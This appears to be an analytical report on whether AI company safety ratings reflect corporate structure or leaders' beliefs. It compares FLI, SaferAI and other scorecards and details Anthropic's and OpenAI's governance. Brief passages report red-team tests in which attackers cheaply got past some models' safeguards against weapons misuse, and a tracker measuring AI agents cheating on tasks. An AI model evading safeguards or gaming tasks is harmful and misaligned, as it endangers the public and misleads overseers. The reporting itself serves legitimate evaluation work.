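# Whether safety ratings of AI companies follow corporate form or leaders' beliefs

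## The question and the terms it uses

A safety rating is a score or grade that an outside body gives an AI company for its safety practices, its published documents or the behaviour of its models. Such ratings come from nonprofits including the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and SaferAI, which scores companies' published policies on severe risks. For FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, came first, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, came second, Meta, the owner of Facebook, came fourth, and Elon Musk's xAI came seventh. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine that are "mission-bound", which here means that a company is legally tied to a public purpose through a charter and a body that can choose directors. They also held the top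 two places in FLI's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025).

The two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, stand out in at least two ways. They have the legal tie, and their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have warned in public that AI could cause a catastrophe. The ranking alone cannot show which of these matters for the scores. In the 2026 table, the widest gap between neighbours is between Google DeepMind, in third place, and Meta, while OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is much smaller. Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary for-profit company, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that he would support a pause in AI development.

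### Corporate forms and safety frameworks

Corporate form means a company's legal type, who holds the votes and who can replace the board. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Startups usually follow this model. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes them as controlled by the founders, the investors or both.

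A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Suppose a PBC has a new model ready to sell, but another round of safety tests would take two months. Directors who choose to wait can point to the charter if shareholders complain about the lost revenue, but the law does not oblige them to wait. The academics Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg note in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that courts generally defer to the board's judgement on how to balance the public purpose against returns.

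Nonprofit control means that a charity appoints or can remove the board of a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company, which is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic has a looser version of this arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board.

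Founder control means that one or a few founders hold enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Founders can get those votes through supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each. For example, if a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares with ten votes each, and other investors own the remaining 90 with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%. The founder can then elect the whole board while owning a tenth of the company. Meta is a familiar example, as its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares with ten votes each. A founder can also have control without special shares by owning most of the company. Founder control is hard to classify in this inquiry because it is a corporate form whose main effect is to leave the leader free to act on their beliefs.

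A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the concept to 2023 and to METR itself, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If a model reaches the danger level OpenAI calls "Critical", for example, OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Companies that are not mission-bound publish frameworks too. METR lists twelve developers with one, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, so any effect of corporate form would have to show in what the frameworks contain and whether companies keep to them.

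### Three explanations, and what would count against each

Under the form hypothesis, a company's legal structure affects its behavior regardless of who leads it. In the company-structure sheet they gave graders, Future of Life Institute researchers explain that in a race to release products, an ordinary for-profit structure may legally compel managers to put shareholders' returns first, even at significant risk to society. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status, or a cap on investors' profits, can create a binding constraint that overrides this short-term financial pressure. If so, a company with such a constraint should keep up good safety practices even under a chief executive who is indifferent to AI risk, and an ordinary company should do worse even under one who is worried about it. It would count against the hypothesis if ordinary companies with worried leaders scored about as well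 as Anthropic and OpenAI, or if a company changed its form but kept its leaders and its score stayed the same.

Eldar and Ørberg apply this kind of reasoning to a dispute of early 2026, in which Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. They explain the episode by corporate structure, whereas many accounts treated it as a clash of values. Anthropic exists primarily to pursue safe AI, under the supervision of its trust, so its directors cannot easily justify a controversial contract as a source of money for good works. OpenAI's directors can, because since a restructuring in October 2025 the business may distribute its surplus to the Foundation, which spends on causes such as health research. The argument predicts a difference between the two mission-bound companies, and Anthropic does outscore OpenAI. But Amodei himself turned the Pentagon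 down, and someone with his views might have done the same at the head of an ordinary company, so the refusal fits either hypothesis.

Weiss doubts that corporate form makes much difference. Formal powers such as board seats and vetoes are only part of control. Investors, large technology partners and founders supply the money, computing power and knowledge that a startup needs, so public-spirited directors may give way to them rather than watch the company fail. Directors of ordinary corporations, meanwhile, already have wide discretion under Delaware law to put safety first, provided they can plausibly present the choice as good for shareholders in the long run. Outsiders with no financial stake may be less tempted by profit, but they may also know less about the product than its founders do and so miss a technical danger. If Weiss is right, a mission-bound form constrains directors less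 than it appears to, and an ordinary form gives them more room to put safety first, so a good deal depends on the people in charge.

Leadership beliefs are what a company's decision-makers think about the likelihood and severity of catastrophic harm from AI. The belief hypothesis is that leaders who fear catastrophe run safer companies, whatever the company's structure. They can do so because a chief executive has a large say in how much the company spends on safety research, who leads that research and when a model ships, which charters rarely settle. The hypothesis fails if equally worried leaders run companies with very different scores, or if a sceptic replaces a worried leader and the company's practices don't change.

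Leaders' beliefs are harder to observe than corporate charters, because outsiders must infer them mostly from public statements. The Future of Life Institute warns against trusting these statements. It found that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This could mean that leaders' beliefs have little influence on what their companies do. It could also mean that the statements don't reliably reflect what leaders believe, in which case the belief hypothesis could still be true but would be harder to test.

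The remaining explanation is a common cause, or confounder, meaning a third factor that produces both the form or beliefs and the score. The obvious candidate is business model. A company that sells to cautious corporate customers may need to look trustworthy, and a public-spirited charter and extensive safety documents would both help. Business model could also affect the scores directly. Mistral, the French company that came last in the index, told Axios that the method penalises open-source work such as its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral releases open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its models' parameters, and it argues that customers can then build the safety controls their own setting requires. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and withdraw the model, and graders can give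 it credit for that. Mistral has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it may still be right. The common-cause explanation is weaker if companies with similar business models, in the same country and with similar disclosure habits, still differ in score according to form or belief.

None of these excludes the others. Form may matter a little and belief a lot, or a worried founder may need a protective charter for the worry to have any lasting effect. Leaders' beliefs may also determine the form. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed by Gioino (2026) for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, says Anthropic's founders could have had any structure they wanted and picked this one. If that is typical, form and belief will tend to occur together, and nine companies may be too few to separate their effects.

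### What hangs on the answer

If corporate form affects safety, charters and voting rights are worth bargaining over, and people have already done so. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers and legal scholars, including three Nobel laureates, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. As Weiss recounts, they asked them to block a plan that would have taken control of OpenAI's business away from its nonprofit parent. The following month the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control. The form hypothesis implies that this was a real gain for safety. Weiss also asks whether governments should require such structures of other AI startups or step in when a company weakens them. Weiss sets two conditions: the structure must change decisions, and it must not deprive the company of so much capital and talent that society ends up worse off. Weiss thinks the best-known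 versions struggle to meet these conditions.

On the form hypothesis, the details of a company's legal structure would matter as well. A supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate its trust and remove the directors the trust appointed, and Gioino reports that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, 2026. The size of that supermajority and the identity of the new shareholders would therefore affect safety. They matter much less if the trust was never what kept Anthropic careful. How long a charter lasts also depends on the rules for changing it. xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, in April 2023 and gave up the status about a year later.

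A corporate form meant to protect safety may instead reduce it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares the AI companies with the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. After a costly boycott and several lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, the reverse of what the directors wanted. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman came back, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. Fried concludes that the attempt to increase safety probably reduced it. The episode does show that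 informal power can defeat formal control, as Weiss would expect. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety practices got worse, since OpenAI still outscores seven of the nine companies and nobody knows how it would have scored if the board had not acted.

If safety depends on leaders' beliefs, a change of leader can create or undo a safety record, and outsiders should care more about succession than about charters. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Fried concludes that nobody should design governance around the people now in charge. "You have to look beyond who are the people there now", Fried told Gioino, and imagine less congenial successors. That advice assumes that a structure can restrain a successor. On a strict version of the belief hypothesis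 it cannot, and the only protection is to choose the successor well.

If a common cause shapes corporate form, leaders' beliefs and safety ratings, campaigners could win every fight over OpenAI's charter, and boards could appoint only chief executives who worry about AI's risks, without much effect on the ratings. Laws that bind every large developer whatever its form, such as the Illinois law requiring independent audits, would then look more useful than either effort. If the ratings mostly reward a way of doing business, the ratings themselves might need fixing.

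### The order of the work

The first step is to establish what the graders looked at, because the scores can't be compared usefully without knowing that. The second is to sort the companies by corporate form and, separately, by their leaders' beliefs. The third is to remove rating items that grade form or leaders' statements directly, because they build in part of the link being tested. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 75% on an item about governing bodies outside the board because the Long-Term Benefit Trust exists, and 50% on another for a strong "tone from the top". The fourth step is to compare companies of different form and belief on the remaining items, and to test business model, country and disclosure as rival explanations. The last step is to follow single companies through a change of form or leader. That comparison has the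 fewest cases, but much else about the company stays the same.

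## What the safety ratings measure and what scores they give

### How FLI arrives at its scores

FLI chose the nine companies in its July 2026 index mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, on April 11, 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. FLI's staff collected evidence on every company up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: the technical documents that companies release with their models, research papers, policies, benchmark results and press reports. The staff also emailed the companies 35 questions about matters companies seldom disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers, and five of the nine replied.

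FLI sorts the evidence under 37 indicators, each covering one practice or outcome, and groups the indicators into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company runs for dangerous abilities in its current models, and whether outsiders check them.
- Current Harms (9) covers how models do on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the quality of the company's safety framework, if it has one.
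- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers what the company discloses, which voluntary codes it has joined and how it lobbies on safety laws.

Most of the seven outside experts who grade the companies are academics in machine learning or AI governance, and one heads a campaign group. Each reviewer reads the evidence in the domains that match their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain, rather than scoring the 37 indicators separately. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat a company's record on whistleblowers as decisive while another barely counts it. To keep standards similar, FLI describes what each grade should mean. A C in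 Current Harms, for example, means "occasional moderate failures" with serious harms mostly under control.

FLI then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Suppose three reviewers give a company a B, a C+ and a C for governance. Those grades are worth 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0, so the company's governance score is 2.43, which has a one-sixth weight in its overall score.

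| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
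| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades because FLI appears to round down. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives OpenAI's Risk Assessment score as 2.54, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) in the table. Rounding probably also explains why OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in FLI's text but a C in its table, because the overall score, 2.28, is just below 2.3. Anthropic, at 2.66, narrowly missed a B-.

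Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. The gap between the two mission-bound companies is therefore larger than the gap between OpenAI and an ordinary company's AI division. OpenAI's 0.27 lead is less than the step from a C to a C+. FLI keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how easily a different panel would have eliminated that lead.

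Different domain weights probably wouldn't change the order at the top. Google DeepMind's letter grade is no better than OpenAI's in any domain, and OpenAI's is no better than Anthropic's, although OpenAI's underlying numerical score is higher in Risk Assessment. The order further down could change more easily, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart. Weighting the domains equally gives some indicators much more influence than others. If reviewers weighed all the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four in Governance, including company structure, would count two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing.

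### How SaferAI scores published frameworks

SaferAI, based in France, examines only what companies' safety frameworks commit them to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) score twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they publish the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. An outsider who disagrees with a score can therefore see where the disagreement lies, which isn't possible with FLI's domain grades.

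SaferAI gives each criterion a percentage. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice and 100% means exemplary implementation. SaferAI reads only documents, though, so a high score can only reflect what a company has written down. The criteria carry different weights within four dimensions, and the dimensions count equally towards the total.

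The first dimension, risk identification, covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has yet described. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit. SaferAI wants these limits in if-then form. For example, a company might write that if a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, then the company's security must be good enough to keep out a specified class of thief. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

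Overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian company, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on every criterion.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |
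| Overall | 51% | 18% |

Even the imaginary company would get only about half the marks. According to the paper, low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and most score near zero on looking for unknown risks. A company has the most room to outscore the others on governance, where seven of the twelve score 0% on internal audit and only Anthropic documents anything like an executive risk officer.

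FLI notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The figures above come from the March 2026 version of the paper, so they predate both that update and the new frameworks that Meta and Google DeepMind published in April.

### Other scorecards

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who says he is worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman (2025) lists actions that companies could take to improve safety and scores each company using public information about what it is doing. In July 2025 Anthropic led with 27%, and Google DeepMind came second, ahead of OpenAI. On planning for the arrival of dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind led with 26%, Anthropic had 14% and OpenAI had zero. FLI gives September 2025 as the site's last update, so these scores do not reflect more than a year of changes.

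Five companies appear in all three scorecards. The SaferAI column uses its July 2025 ratings, which are close in date to Stein-Perlman's.

| Company | FLI, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 35% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 22% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 18% | 3% |

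All three ratings put Anthropic first and xAI last. They differ on the companies in between, including whether OpenAI, the other mission-bound company, ranks near the top. SaferAI scores OpenAI almost level with Anthropic and far ahead of everyone else, while Stein-Perlman's scorecard places it behind a division of an ordinary corporation.

Two academic projects measure other things. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose about their models. In its 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while the average was about 40 and xAI tied for last place with 14. IBM is an ordinary listed corporation, so a company evidently doesn't need a public mission to do well on disclosure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores sixteen companies on public evidence that they kept their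 promises to the US government. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

### Why the raters disagree

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG rating agencies and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between their scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (how a rater judges a given attribute), 38% to scope (which attributes it rates) and 6% to weight (how much each attribute counts).

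AI raters seem to agree more, at least about order. For the five companies in the table, the rank correlation is 0.9 between FLI and SaferAI, 0.9 between FLI and AI Lab Watch, and 0.7 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. These figures deserve little weight, because with five companies swapping two neighbours moves the correlation by 0.1, and the ratings come from different dates. The raters also aren't independent. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, and draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for Existential Safety, so three scorecards with Anthropic on top are weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

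The ratings differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's March 2026 version has them nearly tied, with Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while FLI scores Google DeepMind 0.69 higher than Meta.

Most of this difference comes from what each rating covers. SaferAI rates only safety frameworks, and in FLI's Safety Frameworks domain the two companies are close, with a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta. Given how FLI rounds, those grades differ by less than 0.6 points, out of a total gap of about 4.1 points across all six domains. So at least 85% of FLI's gap comes from things SaferAI doesn't rate. Google DeepMind has much better grades for its testing, its record on current harms and its disclosure. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, has made a compatible point, saying that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few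 solid commitments.

Different weights for the domains can't explain the reversal, because Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all six. The remaining difference, over the frameworks themselves, is small, and it is hard to tell how much of it comes from measurement and how much from timing. FLI's reviewers could read Meta's April 2026 framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". SaferAI's March paper came out too early to include it. If the new framework is as good as Meta says, FLI should have rated Meta more favorably than SaferAI did, but Google DeepMind also revised its framework that April. The methods differ too. SaferAI adds up marks for specific commitments, whereas an FLI reviewer can give credit for a generally sensible approach.

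Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company tends to influence the marks it gives in particular categories. FLI's reviewers know which company they are grading, and some grade it in several domains. If a reviewer already thinks of Anthropic as careful, perhaps because of its charter or what Amodei says, that impression could raise the company's grades on items unrelated to either. Removing the indicators that directly grade form and belief would not remove this influence. Publishing the individual grades would at least let outsiders look for it.

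### The raters' own interests

FLI rates AI companies and also campaigns for AI regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the previous edition's poor grades on a lack of regulation in an interview with Fortune (2025). In October 2025, FLI organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. One of the index's 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another records whether it answered FLI's survey, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with FLI or for not answering its survey.

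This gives FLI a reason to want low grades for the whole industry, but not clearly a reason to prefer Anthropic to Google DeepMind, and comparing corporate form with leaders' beliefs depends on how the companies rank. Bias more plausibly comes from a shared outlook. The people who chose the indicators think catastrophe is a serious possibility, and they included a whole domain on existential safety, which FLI says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. Companies whose leaders share that view are more likely to have done what the indicators measure. A rater who cared mostly about discrimination or copyright might have ranked the companies differently.

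FLI also received $10 million in 2015 from Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, one of the companies FLI rates. The money doesn't appear to help xAI, which came seventh with an F.

SaferAI's conflict of interest is more direct, although it affects a company that FLI doesn't rate. SaferAI helped G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework. An adviser has a reason to score its client generously, and even a scrupulous one will have steered the client towards the practices its criteria reward. G42's score is therefore poor evidence about what produces good frameworks, but this problem doesn't affect Anthropic's or OpenAI's scores.

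### Whether the scores reflect conduct

A rating is useful for this inquiry only if it is related to how companies behave. FLI acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true. It also can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Its ratings omit some important practices, such as spending on security against model theft, because companies rarely publish the figures. Stelling and colleagues' ratings are more limited still, because they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They also warn that a company may not do what its framework says.

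FLI does gather some evidence of practice, and where it can compare practice with documents, the two often differ. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers found OpenAI's record inconsistent with its policy. They found the same problem at Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

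The Current Harms domain is the closest to outcomes, since it rests largely on tests of the models and on documented incidents. It also depends least on companies' own documents. Anthropic still leads with a B-, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have a C-, well ahead of Meta. Of the two mission-bound companies, then, only Anthropic stands out, while OpenAI scores much like its ordinary rivals. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because benchmarks miss much of what happens to real users.

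FLI gives companies credit for testing by outsiders, but says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, which limits the testers' independence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about evaluators' independence and about whether the science is good enough. These doubts matter more for OpenAI's grade than for most other companies' grades, because OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment partly on the strength of its external testing.

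The ratings have also been poor predictors of broken commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that, in FLI's account, commits the company only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic had topped FLI's index two months earlier, and it topped the next edition too. It also kept the best grade for its framework, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pledges, so Anthropic could retreat and still be ahead. A high score is therefore little evidence that a company will keep its promises when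 doing so becomes difficult.

It is harder to decide whether accidents at highly rated companies should count against their scores. The leading companies have the most capable models and many users, so more can go wrong, and the more open companies report more of their incidents. Counting incidents alone would make a company that discloses little look safe. An incident is better evidence against a score when it shows that a practice the graders credited wasn't working.

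Anthropic's military work is a case of this kind. Reviewers praised its firm limits on uses such as domestic surveillance but criticised other military engagements, including a reported link between its model and an air strike on a school in Iran. On June 10, a week after FLI stopped collecting evidence, Bloomberg Law reported that Amodei didn't know how the military had used the model in that strike. Amodei said the use would not have broken Anthropic's rules, because a human made the final decision. He may be right, but a limit is less effective if the company can't see whether its customer is respecting it, and a reviewer who had seen the Bloomberg Law report might reasonably have given a lower grade. OpenAI has a comparable weak point. It told FLI that outsiders finished testing its model only after the model had been used broadly inside the company. Serious harm caused by a model during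 such a period would count directly against OpenAI's grade for Risk Assessment.

A more direct check is to test the models themselves. In July 2026, after FLI's reviewers had received their evidence, the research group FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get four companies' models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of Google's and xAI's each broke for under $300. These results fit FLI's scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but Google DeepMind did worse than expected from its score, which was close to OpenAI's. This is some evidence that the ratings track real differences, and that the gap between the mission-bound companies and Google DeepMind may be wider than the index shows, though it comes from one test of one kind of safeguard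 on four models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides broader measurements, with safety test results for 78 model releases. The tests cover how well safeguards resist misuse and how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has its own tie to a rated company, since its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differ greatly in how they behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. That pattern could reflect how a company releases its models as much as who controls the company or what its leaders believe. These measurements can be used to check the ratings but can't replace them, because a company's safety record also includes things that no test of a finished model can capture, such as whether managers would delay a release.

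## Who controls each company

Whether managers would delay a release depends partly on who could make them do it, and it is hard to tell who that is from a company's legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), but a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors and a charity chooses all of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI belong to ordinary for-profit corporations where a few founders can outvote everyone else.

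Three questions distinguish the companies better than their corporate labels do. The first is who can replace the board, because whoever can do so has the final say on most other matters. The second is who can remove the chief executive, which determines how freely the chief executive can act on their own beliefs. The third is who can stop a release, which bears most directly on safety and is what companies disclose least about. The table shows the position in early December 2026 and lists companies in the order of the Future of Life Institute's July ranking. For units of larger groups, "board" means the parent company's board.

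| Company | Who can replace the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust (majority of seats); the founders (the rest) | The board | Management or the board | Mission-bound, with founder control of most other votes |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board | Management, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | Mission-bound, nonprofit control |
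| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Alphabet's management | Executives; no independent body is known | Founder control of the parent |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A board that Zuckerberg elects | Zuckerberg | Founder control |
| Z.ai | Shareholders, with the founders' group the largest | The board | Management or Chinese regulators | Listed company, no known majority holder |
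| Alibaba Cloud | Shareholders, but a partnership of insiders nominates the majority | Alibaba's board or management | Management or Chinese regulators | Insider control of the parent |
| xAI | Elon Musk | A board that Musk elects | Musk | Founder control of the parent |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Liang | Liang or Chinese regulators | Founder control |
| Mistral | Founders and investors, in unpublished proportions | Unpublished | Management | Private company, control unclear |

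### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator two days before trading began, describes the new voting rules that came with the sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no general vote on other matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share carries any right to profits.

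The public buys Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that these shares can never add up to more than 49.9% of the general vote, and that Anthropic warns buyers they generally can't affect any outcome. Amazon and Google mainly hold another class, which has no votes except where the law requires them.

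The voting power of Anthropic's seven founders is far greater than their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, and that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the founders own about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do, they will own roughly 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

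The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so the trust's directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei against the other founders' wishes, but the trust has seldom had a working majority. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) describes the seven-seat board as of early October in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, preferred shareholders had elected one director, and the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The fourth trust director had resigned in May, about a month after the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The chief executive breaks ties, so the vacancy gave Amodei the deciding vote on most questions. He can't break a tie when he has a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal.

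The trust has less say over releases than its power over the board might suggest. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as the newsletter Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Both descriptions can be right. According to loops, the company must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust can then ask its directors to object. If Amodei wanted to release a model next week and the trustees thought it dangerous, they could not refuse permission themselves and would have to either persuade directors to intervene or replace those directors.

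The trustees' backgrounds matter for the same reason. In late October, four of the five seats were filled: by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that trustees are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which may give them some reason to want to stay. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the other trustees decide whether a colleague stays.

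The trust is also subject to the supermajority override, which lawyers describe as a kind of failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the listing, argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. In October, loops found no override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

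The listing changed who would have to agree to override the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can do so if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of share, Class E, which votes only on a few matters. No supermajority of the general vote is possible without the founders, which largely addresses the fear that stock market investors would buy control of Anthropic and dismantle the trust. But the managers and their staff are now the people best placed to remove the trust's check on management.

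### OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement is simpler on paper. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the operating company's directors regardless of the size of its stake, which was about 26% at the October 2025 restructuring, slightly below Microsoft's. The operating company's board can dismiss Sam Altman, and if the board refuses, the Foundation can replace it.

The weakness is that the two boards overlap heavily. At the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise. The exception was Gray Swan's Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. To overrule the supervised board, directors who sit on both would have to reverse decisions they had helped make.

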